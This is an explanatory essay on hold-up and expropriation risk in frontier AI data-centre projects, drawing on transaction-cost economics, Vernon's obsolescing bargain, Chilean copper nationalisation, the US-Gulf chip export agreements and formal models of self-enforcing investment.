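# Fast-Depreciating AI Compute and Continuous Reinvestment as a Check on Hold-Up

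## Hold-up and the parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project is an effort to build and run AI models as capable as any in existence. It takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, as much electricity as a large city uses, buildings, engineers and tens of billions of dollars. Few companies or countries have all of these themselves, so they pool what they have. The finished data centre then stands in one place, under one government, which exposes the other parties to risks familiar to investors in mines and refineries. The government, or the partner that runs the site, might seize the assets, taking control of them without the owners' consent. Or it might leave ownership unchanged and use its position to demand a bigger share. Economists call this second risk hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner after that partner has made an investment it cannot take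 back.

### How hold-up works

Suppose a company spends 100 on a plant to serve a single customer, who has promised to pay 100 for the output over the plant's life, ignoring running costs and profit. The best outside offer for the plant would be 20. The company can refuse any price below 100 before it builds, but afterwards it can only accept what the customer offers or take the 20. If the customer then offers 25, the company loses 75 by accepting and 80 by refusing, so it accepts. The customer can therefore demand most of the 80 between the outside offer and the promised price. That 80 is the sunk cost, the part of the spending that no later decision can recover.

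*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) is the classic treatment of hold-up. In its example, the owner of a printing press installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would earn $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, so $3,000 of the daily payment depends on keeping it where it is. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, so the first can force the price down by about $2,000 before the owner switches customers. Without the second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk. The amount a partner can extract therefore depends on who else wants the asset, as well as on what it cost.

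The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. A daily newspaper cannot go without a press while it waits for a court to rule, so the owner's threat to remove the machine is credible even where the contract plainly forbids it. This side of the argument gets less attention in discussions of foreign investment, where the investor is usually the victim, but it matters a good deal for AI because a chip supplier is in roughly the same position as the press owner.

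Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for work on these problems, called the underlying condition asset specificity. An asset is specific to the extent that it loses productive value when its owner moves it to another use or user. His prize lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), lists several sources of specificity, among them location, physical design, workers' know-how and timing. Many bidders may compete for a contract at first, but once one of them has made the specific investment, the two parties to the contract depend on each other and the competition is over. Klein and colleagues contrast oil pipelines with tankers. A pipeline from one field to one refinery is worth little to anyone else, but a tanker can sail to another customer, so nobody can hold its owner up for much.

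People cannot settle everything in a contract beforehand because they cannot foresee enough. Williamson claims that all complex contracts are incomplete for this reason, and that the gaps get worse as the contract gets longer and more things have to fit together. AI contracts are long and involve many such things. According to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing capacity between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. The two companies could fix that sum, but they could hardly list every dispute about hardware, power or security that might come up in 2031.

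Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership of an asset as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner of a data centre abroad legally holds that right, but whoever controls access to the site and its power supply may hold it in practice.

Contract terms that protect one side can also expose the other. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 percent, so that Fisher could safely invest in stamping machines suited to General Motors' cars. Demand for closed bodies then rose sharply, General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to the assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. This account comes from Klein and colleagues, and Ronald Coase, whose work they were building on, later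 disputed their reading of the case. The remedy was a merger, which is not available to two states in a dispute over a data centre.

### Why the problem is worse between states

Klein and colleagues distinguish two ways of keeping a partner to its word. An outside body, usually a court, can enforce an explicit guarantee, or the partner can be deterred from cheating by the expected loss of future business. Courts are slow even within one country. Nearly three years after Westinghouse reneged on its contracts to supply uranium, no court had ruled on the lawsuits, and the customers that settled had accepted substantially less than they were owed under their contracts.

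Courts can do little to enforce a bargain between states, because the host government is a party to the bargain and also writes the law that governs it. An international tribunal may award damages to a foreign investor, but it has no police to recover the servers. Williamson observes in *Economics of governance* that people who cannot count on a state to enforce their contracts turn to private ordering, meaning arrangements that they police themselves. The main remaining safeguard is the threat to withdraw future business, which works only if that business is worth more to the host than what it could seize today.

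### What a project consists of

This is where it matters what an AI project is made of, since its parts wear out, or fall behind, at very different speeds.

Chips and servers do the computing. They include graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, along with the memory and networking that connect them. Their economic life, the time during which they earn more than they cost to run, is short, but estimates vary. *Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar, 2025) reports one to three years, while company accounts use five or six. Like tankers, they have many potential buyers, which protects an owner who can ship them out. Resale offers no protection if the host stops them at the border, so an asset can be safe from ordinary hold-up and still be exposed to seizure.

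Site assets are the land, buildings, cooling, power plant and grid connection. Like pipelines, they last a long time, and no contributor can take them away. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that tracks the company, reported that Microsoft expects its long-lived data-centre assets to remain in use for 15 years or more.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a file, and if someone who holds the file copies it, the owner loses only exclusivity. But the owner can never be sure of recovering every copy.

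Software and support cover the ongoing supply of drivers, security fixes, spare parts, licences and newer models that keeps a site useful. A contributor can cut off most of this supply quickly and remotely.

Skilled staff run the cluster and train the next model. Klein and colleagues point out that a firm can solve hold-up over a machine by owning it, but cannot do the same with its workers because the law forbids slavery. For the same reason, a party that seizes the project can lock the building, but unless it is ready to detain the engineers, they can leave with what they learned on the job.

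### Where the money goes

The best-known breakdown of spending on AI data centres comes from McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, which projects $5.2 trillion of capital spending by 2030. It assigns 60 percent to chips and computing hardware, 25 percent to power, cooling and electrical equipment, and 15 percent to land, materials and construction. The hardware figure allows for replacing AI chips every four years, according to the notes that the bank MUFG reprinted in *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025). The projection leaves out software because software needs relatively little capital. That omission is reasonable in a spending forecast but would be a mistake in a study of bargaining power, because a site may be unable to run without a cheap input.

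Newer figures are similar, with hardware's share perhaps a little higher. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that two-thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from about half in the autumn of 2025. A single company's quarterly spending varies with its building schedule, so the rise may not last. For a single site, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68 percent, buys computing hardware. Mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of the total, and cooling only about 4 percent, according to Bernstein analysts cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

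McKinsey's *The data center dividend* puts land at about $0.1 trillion of the $6.7 trillion for all data centres, AI and conventional, or roughly 1.5 percent. A host that contributed only the land would therefore have paid for a very small share of the project but would have physical control of nearly all of it.

These splits cover only a few years of spending, so they understate how much of a project's cost is still to come when it opens. Epoch AI's figures are $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else. If the site lasts 15 years and its owner replaces the servers every five, it will need three sets of servers, which will cost $90 billion at constant prices. Two of those sets will arrive after the site opens. Hardware's share of the total rises from 68 percent to about 87 percent.

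The result is sensitive to how long the servers last. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a May 2026 estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. (This measure includes running costs and spreads capital costs over each asset's life, so it differs from McKinsey's 60 percent.) In the underlying model, a dollar of servers costs about 24 cents a year to finance and write off, compared with about 13 cents for a dollar of building. Epoch AI calculates that the site costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. A government that seized such a site could easily pay the $0.9 billion in annual operating costs, such as electricity and wages, but replacing the servers would be hard.

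Companies already plan around these lifespans. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that the company limits the risk of overinvesting by buying processors to match the length of its customers' contracts. If a chip has paid for itself by the time the contract comes up for renewal, Microsoft has little unrecovered investment for the customer to hold up.

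### Who might seize, and who contributes

The most obvious party to seize the machines is the host country, which can pass a law, send in the police or order local staff to stop obeying the owner. Quite a few countries could be hosts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take around half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, but that countries like these could still build a few gigawatt-scale sites. A company or state in a joint project could also seize the machines, if it has physical control of them and refuses to hand them over.

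The contributors are chip designers, the governments that license their exports, AI developers with weights to supply, investors, engineers, and the large cloud companies. Herrera puts the expected capital spending of four of these cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, at more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly for data centres. The roles overlap, since a host that pays for half the chips is also a contributor and has its own investment to lose.

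### The question

Klein and colleagues give an example that is close to the AI case. A farmer has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that will sell for $400,000, and needs another $50,000 to pick and ship it. At harvest the pickers, who can keep other workers out, demand $390,000. They can get it because the fruit is about to rot and the farmer's money is already spent. But they can do this only once, because the farmer will not invest in another crop for them to take. Someone who seizes a copper mine, by contrast, can keep digging for decades. A frontier AI project has a long-lived site but short-lived chips and models. The question is whether it is enough like the orchard that the prospect of future investment would restrain whoever controls the current chips and models.

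There are four main views on hold-up in a frontier AI project. The first treats a data centre like a mine, where power passes to whoever controls the site once the investment has been made. Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Others expect the site's holder to cooperate, because the assets it could seize would soon be worth less than the future contributions it would lose. A third view is that this dependence on further contributions gives the chip supplier power to hold up the host. Sceptics reply that one seizure may be enough if, by then, the models on the site are so capable that the holder no longer needs the next delivery.

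## The view that power passes to whoever holds the site

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, developed his argument mainly from oil and minerals. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) he tried to explain why governments so often turned against agreements they had gladly signed with foreign companies a few years earlier. He argued that bargaining power shifts over the life of a project, so terms that suited both sides at the start stop suiting the host government.

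At the start of a mining project, nobody knows whether it will succeed. The company has money, technology and customers, while the government has a stretch of desert that may contain nothing worth mining, and the company could invest in another country instead. The government therefore offers low taxes and a long concession. The company then spends its money, most of which it cannot recover. If the mine succeeds, the risk that justified the generous terms is gone. Local engineers and officials learn the business, and politicians notice how much profit is leaving the country. The government asks for more, and the company agrees because it would lose nearly everything by leaving.

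Suppose a mine costs 100 and has a one in four chance of success. A company that wants only to break even on average needs 400 from each success, to cover its cost and that of three failures. Before anyone drills, both sides consider 400 fair. Afterwards the government sees a company earning 400 on an outlay of 100, and it may never have seen the failures, which could be in other countries. The company will keep mining as long as it receives more than its running costs, so the government can take most of the 400.

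In the dispute over the printing press, the publisher's power came only from the cost of moving the machine. In Vernon's account, the host country also gains power because the uncertainty has gone and its own people can increasingly do the work. It can get much of what it wants through taxes, local hiring rules or a state shareholding, without seizing anything.

### Copper in Chile

Theodore Moran, a political scientist, traced this process through half a century of Chilean copper mining in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974). Two American companies dominated the industry. Kennecott ran the El Teniente mine, and Anaconda bought the Chuquicamata mine from the Guggenheim family in 1923. Both mines had low-grade ore, and mining it required a great deal of capital and new processing methods, which Chile lacked. In the mid-1920s the state took roughly 12 percent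 of the companies' profits. It raised the rate repeatedly, to well over half by the early 1950s. It also made the companies buy pesos for their local costs at an artificial exchange rate, which acted as a further tax.

The companies stopped expanding, and Chile's share of the world market fell. In 1955 Chile offered them a "New Deal", with a tax of 50 percent plus a surcharge of 25 percent that shrank as a company raised its output. The new investment disappointed the government. In 1967 it bought 51 percent of El Teniente for $80 million. Kennecott lent the money back to expand the mine, in exchange for a much lower tax rate and a contract to keep managing it. Anaconda agreed to sell 51 percent of its main mines in 1969. By then Chileans held most of the technical and supervisory jobs.

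In July 1971, under President Salvador Allende, the Chilean Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines. Allende then calculated that the companies had made $774 million in excess profits since 1955, which cancelled any compensation for the three largest mines. The companies got some money only in 1974, from the military government that had overthrown Allende.

The whole story fits Vernon's argument, but Moran's account complicates it in two ways. First, Chile's power did not grow steadily. Whenever the government wanted bigger mines, it had to offer the companies better terms, and it toughened them again once the companies had built. Second, domestic politics affected the timing. Conservative landowners had long protected the companies in Congress, and stopped partly out of anger at American support for land reform. A host's bargaining strength determines what it could impose, but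 it may not use that strength for years, or may use it for reasons that have little to do with the project.

### The case that a data centre is like a mine

The electricity supply may be the hardest of a data centre's long-lived site assets to replace. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares computing power with oil because both need huge upfront investment, and describes how slow permits and crowded grids in the United States push AI companies to build abroad. A company that has found a gigawatt of power in the Gulf can't easily find another elsewhere.

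The host can use this leverage without seizing any chips, for example by taxing the site's electricity. A site that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax of five cents per kilowatt-hour would raise about $440 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $7 billion to $13 billion a year. The tax would add only 3 to 6 percent to that, so few tenants would leave over it.

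They might well pay much more. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion for servers per gigawatt comes to $6 billion a year over five years. If moving the servers to another country kept them switched off for six months, the owner would lose $3 billion of their working life, before paying for transport or a new building. The host could demand a one-off payment of nearly that much and the owner would still do better to stay. This weakens the comparison between chips and tankers, because a chip earns nothing until it is installed in a building with power, and the industry is short of such buildings.

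If the owner tries to leave, the host can keep the chips by force, since they are all in a few buildings whose locations it knows.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the political version of this argument in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), just before the Gulf agreements. They warned that large chip exports would put a vital technology at the mercy of autocratic governments and create a dependence like America's old one on Gulf oil. They wanted to keep the largest AI operations out of the region. But they also thought the shortage of electricity was overblown, since much of it comes from regulation and since Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have energy to spare. If they are right, a Gulf host has less power over where a company builds next, though it keeps its power over what the company has already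 built there.

### The terms of the Gulf agreements

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a joint project of G42, the UAE's leading AI company, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

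The two governments published few details, but Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* cites press reports that the UAE could buy the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies running data centres on the campus, which could eventually hold 2.5 million chips. At that rate, the campus would take five years to fill. G42 would then have 500,000 chips and the American companies 2 million, so a seizure would multiply G42's stock by five, though the oldest chips would be five years old.

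It matters whether the American companies own the chips or rent them. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, reports that G42 funds and owns the Stargate campus, while American companies are expected to run the models and cloud services inside it. Just Security raised the possibility that G42 would own the entire cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their portions. American officials could then fear that one national project would take over all the chips on the site. As owner, G42 could simply refuse to renew a lease, but the tenant would have less to lose because G42 would have paid for the hardware. If the American companies owned their servers, they would have much more at stake, but the UAE would have to take their property openly.

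Some contracts include protection against this. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a seat on its board. According to Chavez, Microsoft runs its own closed-off section inside G42's data centres, and their agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft can avoid the UAE's courts. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE. The expected export conditions include activity logs and a right of inspection for American officials. These would help catch someone smuggling chips to China but would do little to stop a government that had decided to keep the chips.

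Saudi Arabia's agreements, also from May 2025, include both kinds of ownership. Amazon and Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced that they would jointly invest more than $5 billion in a data-centre zone where Amazon will use its own servers. In a separate project, Nvidia agreed to supply an initial 18,000 chips for sites that Humain is expected to own and operate. Vernon's argument applies to Amazon, which will have equipment in the kingdom, but hardly to Nvidia, which sells the chips and has nothing on the site to lose once Humain has paid.

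Just Security expected leverage to shift as the deals played out over several years. The United States could withdraw or limit export licences if it thought the hosts had broken the terms. The Gulf states could freeze payments, turn to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips, either because they thought Washington had not kept its side of the deal or because AI had become so important that they felt they had to control it. That last motive comes from a growing need for the chips, unlike in Vernon's account, where Chile pressed harder as it came to need the companies less.

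### Licences, deliveries and war, to December 2026

The chips arrived far more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Earlier the same day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000. In May 2026 Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that G42 had not yet received any of its promised chips (Bhakta, 2026, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*).

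By then the United States had gone to war with Iran, and Adamson noted that Iran had targeted data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Iran also named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the UAE is now replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This makes the long-lived half of the project more expensive and less certain to last. It may also make a seizure somewhat less rewarding, because chips spread over many sites are harder to combine for training one large model, though the UAE's police can still reach all the sites.

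The war seems to have improved the UAE's terms. On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department let the UAE's government agencies, including its defence ministry, buy advanced chips without a licence. G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies received the same right. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the department credited the UAE with a key role in the American campaign against Iran and cited Emirati investments in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. The rule includes no yearly ceiling, so it is unclear how far the figure of 500,000 still applies.

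G42 and Core42 have this right only until April 6, 2027, unless the department extends it. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means. Washington is asking the host's own champion to become American while its data centres stay in Abu Dhabi, the reverse of what Chile did in the 1960s when it turned American mines into Chilean ones.

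Other hosts have also gained access to AI chips. In Saudi Arabia, Humain already serves customers with chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain announced plans for about 27,000 more Nvidia processors, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. On November 23 the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company may receive a third of them, compared with the fifth that G42 was to get in 2025.

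The UAE's flagship, Stargate UAE, had not opened by late October. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still said its first 200 megawatts were expected to start operating in 2026. American policy could also tighten again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 19 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and countries that tolerate evasion may lose their favourable export status. Hancock reports that the upheaval at Nvidia after the fall of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave members of Congress new grounds to push for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

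The UAE obtained much better terms within fourteen months of the first announcement, but the timing does not fit Vernon's process. G42 had received no chips under the deal two months before the July rule, so the UAE can hardly have won those terms by threatening chips already on its land. It had help in a war and a great deal of money to offer, and it can withhold both in future. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return.

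### Which parts resemble a mine

The land, buildings and power supply match Vernon's description, except that in Abu Dhabi the host is paying for them. Anaconda and Kennecott owned the shafts and smelters that Chile took, whereas G42 owns the Stargate campus, so the UAE would gain nothing by seizing it. American companies will mostly have servers there, the part of the site least like a mine. The comparison would be closer in a country where foreign companies had also financed the buildings and the power plant.

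Even so, owning the site gives the host some power over its tenants, through rents and electricity prices. But a host that drove its tenants away would have to find another use for the campus's electricity. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus at full size could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

Vernon's point about risk applies only partly to AI compute. Once a company has found copper and built the mine, the largest uncertainty is over for decades. An AI company that has filled one hall with chips still doesn't know what the next generation will cost or whether customers will want it, so the host has to persuade the company to take a new risk with every round of equipment.

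Local skill in the Gulf is growing but remains incomplete. Humain expects to run its Nvidia sites itself, and Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, describes new universities, Emirati language models and a Saudi programme to support dozens of chip-design firms. Chile could do without Anaconda once its engineers had learned every stage of mining and smelting copper. Running data centres, which Gulf engineers are now learning to do, is a much smaller part of what an AI project needs. The Gulf states would still have to buy advanced chips, and in 2025 China could not replace American supplies. Just Security noted that the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips.

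Buyers of computing power also care more about who is selling it than buyers of copper do. Copper from a nationalised mine is chemically the same as any other copper, and Chile could sell it on the world market, although Kennecott tried to stop some shipments in foreign courts. In the Gulf, American companies were to use four-fifths of the UAE's chips, and 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan are for one unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A government that seized the servers would probably lose those customers the same day, though this would matter less if it wanted the chips for its own army or models.

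Time is probably the biggest difference between a copper mine and a data centre. Chile took nearly fifty years to get from a 12 percent tax to nationalisation, and the copper was still in the ground at the end. In 1955 and 1967 it had to offer the companies better terms because it wanted them to invest again. The host of a data centre whose servers last five years would be in that position each time they needed replacing.

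## The view that future investment protects the investor

A host that needs new equipment every few years has a reason to treat its investors well today. Economists have modeled the strength of that reason in several papers, mostly for factories, mines and oil fields. The parties in these models have no court to turn to, so they rely on a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it would lose more in future gains by breaking it than it would gain now.

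### The Thomas and Worrall model

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, studied a multinational company and a host country that deal with each other year after year. The host has an investment opportunity but lacks the technology, skills or finance to use it. Each year, the company decides how much to invest before either side knows whether the year will be good or bad, which determines how much the investment produces. The host then decides how much of the output the company may take home, and it can keep everything.

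The model has no final year, because a known end date would make the agreement collapse. If both sides knew which year would be the last, the host would keep everything in that year, since it would have nothing left to lose. The company would foresee this and not invest that year. The host would then have nothing to lose in the year before either, so the agreement would fail in that year too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year.

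The penalty for a seizure is that the company never invests again. The host cannot run the project alone, so its income from it falls to zero. It leaves the company's share alone as long as

t + αV ≥ Y

where Y is this year's output and t is the part of it that the agreement gives the host. V is the value, at the start of next year, of everything the host expects to receive from then on, and α is the discount factor, meaning what a dollar due next year is worth today. By seizing, the host gets Y and nothing afterwards. By cooperating, it gets t now and keeps its claim on the future. The condition is hardest to meet in good years, when there is most to take. The company has a condition too: it leaves if its expected future profits fall below zero.

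### Why investment starts low and then rises

The best agreement changes from year to year even though the project stays the same, because a late payment protects the company for longer than an early one. Money that the host receives today gives it a reason to behave only today, but if the company promises to pay the same money with interest in three years, the host would forfeit it if it seized anything before then. Thomas and Worrall assume at first that the host is indifferent to risk and discounts the future at the same rate as the company, so it doesn't mind waiting. As the payment date gets closer, the promise becomes more valuable, and the company can safely put more within the host's reach.

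In their own numerical example, good and bad years are equally likely. A bad year produces nothing, and a good year produces four times the square root of the sum invested. The efficient investment, beyond which another dollar no longer pays for itself, is 1. With a discount factor of 7/8, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 14 percent, their formulas give this path:

| Good years so far | Investment (efficient level = 100) | Value of the host's future receipts | Value of the company's future profits | Company's share of the total |
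|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 76% |
| 1 | 43 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 70% |
| 2 | 70 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 56% |

The company starts by investing about a quarter of the efficient amount. If the first year is good, this produces 2.03, which the host could seize. The host is promised future payments worth 2.32 at the start of the next year, or 2.03 today, which is just enough to deter it from seizing the output. The host receives nothing that year. Its first payment, about 0.25, comes in the third good year, and from then on it can expect about 0.89 of the 4 produced in each good year. A bad year changes nothing because there is no output for the host to seize.

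The company could invest the full amount from the start only by promising the host payments worth 3.6 at the outset, about twice as much. It prefers to give up some early output, so investment begins too low even though nobody ever seizes anything.

Thomas and Worrall (1994) present the fall in the company's expected returns as an extension of Vernon's obsolescing bargain. The two are similar, but in this model the company agrees to the decline in advance and invests more as its share shrinks. In Chile, by contrast, the copper companies stopped expanding as the government's demands grew. A rising share for the host government is therefore poor evidence of hold-up, and whether investors keep investing is a better indicator.

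In the same example, the company can eventually reach efficient investment only if the host is patient enough, with a discount factor of at least 2/3 (an interest rate of at most 50 percent). With a discount factor of 5/8, investment levels off at about 83 percent of the efficient level, and by then the host takes all the expected profit. A risk-averse host may want some payments earlier, but investment still rises over time if the host is not too risk-averse.

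The company might not stay away forever after a seizure, since both sides could gain from starting again. Thomas and Worrall also consider the case where they restart on the terms the host got at the beginning. The rising pattern remains, but efficient investment requires a more patient host. In a simpler example without bad years, the highest interest rate that allows efficient investment falls from 100 percent to about 41 percent.

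### When the equipment lasts longer

These results depend on the assumption that the equipment wears out completely within one period, so a host that seizes the output gets no working machines. This assumption suits chips much better than mines. A period can be longer or shorter than a year. If a set of chips lasts three years and the annual interest rate is 10 percent, the discount factor from one set to the next is 0.75, which is still above the 2/3 that the first example requires. At 20 percent a year, the discount factor is 0.58, which is too low for full investment.

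Thomas and Worrall then assume that equipment lasts more than one period. A fixed fraction wears out each period, and the company replaces it and may add more. If the host seizes the operation, it now gets the surviving equipment as well as the output, and it can sell the equipment if it can't operate it. Suppose equipment that cost 100 has just produced 50. A seizure brings 115 (50 plus 65) if 35 percent of the equipment has worn out, and 147 if only 3 percent has.

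Durable equipment also weakens the company's threat to withhold future investment. In the long run, the company in this model invests just enough to replace what wears out. On a stock of 100, that is 35 a year for the fast-depreciating equipment and 3 a year for the durable equipment. The host of the durable project would lose less future investment by taking the equipment, and it also has more to take.

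The company still builds up its capital gradually. But bigger projects aren't always more dangerous in models with durable capital. Cole and English, in *Direct Investment*, considered many small foreign investors in a country with an unpredictable economy and found that, under reasonable assumptions, more investment makes seizure less likely. Small investors may still choose the wrong amount, so their safety would depend on total investment, which none of them controls.

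### Know-how that the investor can take away

Companies can also protect themselves without promising more equipment. Thomas and Worrall mention several methods from earlier studies, including splitting an operation between countries, using technology that is difficult to run without outside help, and producing a steady stream of innovations. All of these reduce a plant's value to the host at the time of seizure.

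*A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1982) models this idea. Foreigners bring capital, which the host can seize, and managers, who leave if it does. If a factory earns 100 a year with the foreign managers and 60 without them, the host will seize it unless cooperating gives the host at least 60. Investors foresee this and bring in only as much capital as they expect the host to leave alone. In the simplest version of the model, seizures never happen, but the fear of them still reduces investment. A country that has never seized foreign capital may therefore be losing a lot of investment because it has the power to do so.

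This protects the investor only if nobody else will supply the managers. If the host already has enough managers of its own, it will seize any amount of foreign capital, so foreigners will not invest.

Eaton and Gersovitz also found that when many investors compete, a heavier penalty for seizure makes the host richer because it encourages them to invest more. But when there is only one foreign investor, a heavier penalty leaves the host worse off. This second case matters for AI because so few companies can supply the best chips.

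*Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp 2008) combines know-how with repeated investment. In its model, a government that seizes a project runs it and earns a fraction φ of the most profit the company could make. If φ is above a certain ceiling, no agreement can hold and the company never invests. In Opp's main example, the government has a discount factor of 0.75, equivalent to an interest rate of 33 percent, and the ceiling is about 0.51. With the same technology, his formula gives a ceiling of 0.78 for a government that discounts at 11 percent a year and 0.20 for one that discounts at 100 percent, so the more impatient the government is, the worse it must be at running the project for the company to invest.

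A host can therefore lose by getting better at the work. In Opp's example, the host's income rises with φ up to about 0.44, because a host with a better alternative can insist on a larger share. Beyond that point, the company has no profit left to give up, so it invests less and the host's income falls. Once φ passes 0.51, the company leaves.

The investor's know-how doesn't protect output that already exists. Even a host with a φ of zero would need about 65 percent of the profit in this example, because it could still take the current year's production. The equipment in Opp's model, like that in the basic Thomas and Worrall model, lasts only one period. As an example of know-how protecting investors, Opp cites Bolivia, which in 2006 had to abandon a planned seizure of its gas industry because it lacked local expertise.

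For an AI project, φ would depend on how well the seized cluster runs without its suppliers' software support, spare parts and engineers. The staff training under way in the Gulf would raise φ but leave the host just as dependent on new chips.

### Investing in small steps

Thomas Schelling saw staging mainly as a way to make threats believable. *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses the example of foreign aid. If a donor threatens to end all its aid over any misuse, the recipient may not believe it, because carrying out the threat would hurt both sides so much. The recipient is more likely to believe a threat to cut aid a little for each small misuse. If it doesn't, the donor can make the first few cuts with little harm to itself, and the recipient learns to expect more if the misuse continues.

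Schelling's method works only if both the offence and the punishment come in small steps, so it is better suited to hold-up than to outright seizure. An investor can respond to a one-cent rise in the host's electricity price by slightly delaying the next delivery, but a small delay is not an adequate response if the host sends in soldiers and takes everything at once.

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, showed that investing in small steps can protect an investor who has no other protection. In their model, a seller's investment benefits only the buyer, who can enjoy it without paying, and the parties cannot write an enforceable contract. The buyer would pay nothing after receiving the whole investment at once, so the seller would never begin. But if the seller invests a little and waits for payment before continuing, the buyer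 has a reason to pay as long as the remaining investment is worth more to it than the payment due.

In their example the efficient investment is again 1, and after every instalment there is a 10 percent chance that the relationship ends for an outside reason. The best sequence of instalments is 0.20, then about 0.11, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.04. On average the parties achieve 90 percent of the greatest possible gain, compared with nothing if the seller had to invest all at once.

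The instalments have to shrink because the seller's investment is permanent. As the total approaches its limit, the buyer has less left to receive, so it would pay only for a very small step. In the Thomas and Worrall model, investment rises instead, because each period's equipment wears out and the host needs the same amount again. Chips are closer to the second case. In year ten, a contributor that replaces a fifth of a cluster every year can still usefully threaten to stop investing, whereas someone building a dam in stages has little left to withhold when the last stage is nearly finished.

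Pitchford and Snyder's result depends heavily on the assumption that inspecting and paying for each step costs nothing. Even a small fixed cost per step would eventually exceed the gain from another tiny instalment, and both sides would then know that the sequence must end. The buyer would have no reason to pay for the last step, so the investor would not make it, and the same reasoning would rule out each earlier step. They also concede that some investments cannot be divided into small steps. Servers can easily be delivered a row at a time, but half a power station is of little use.

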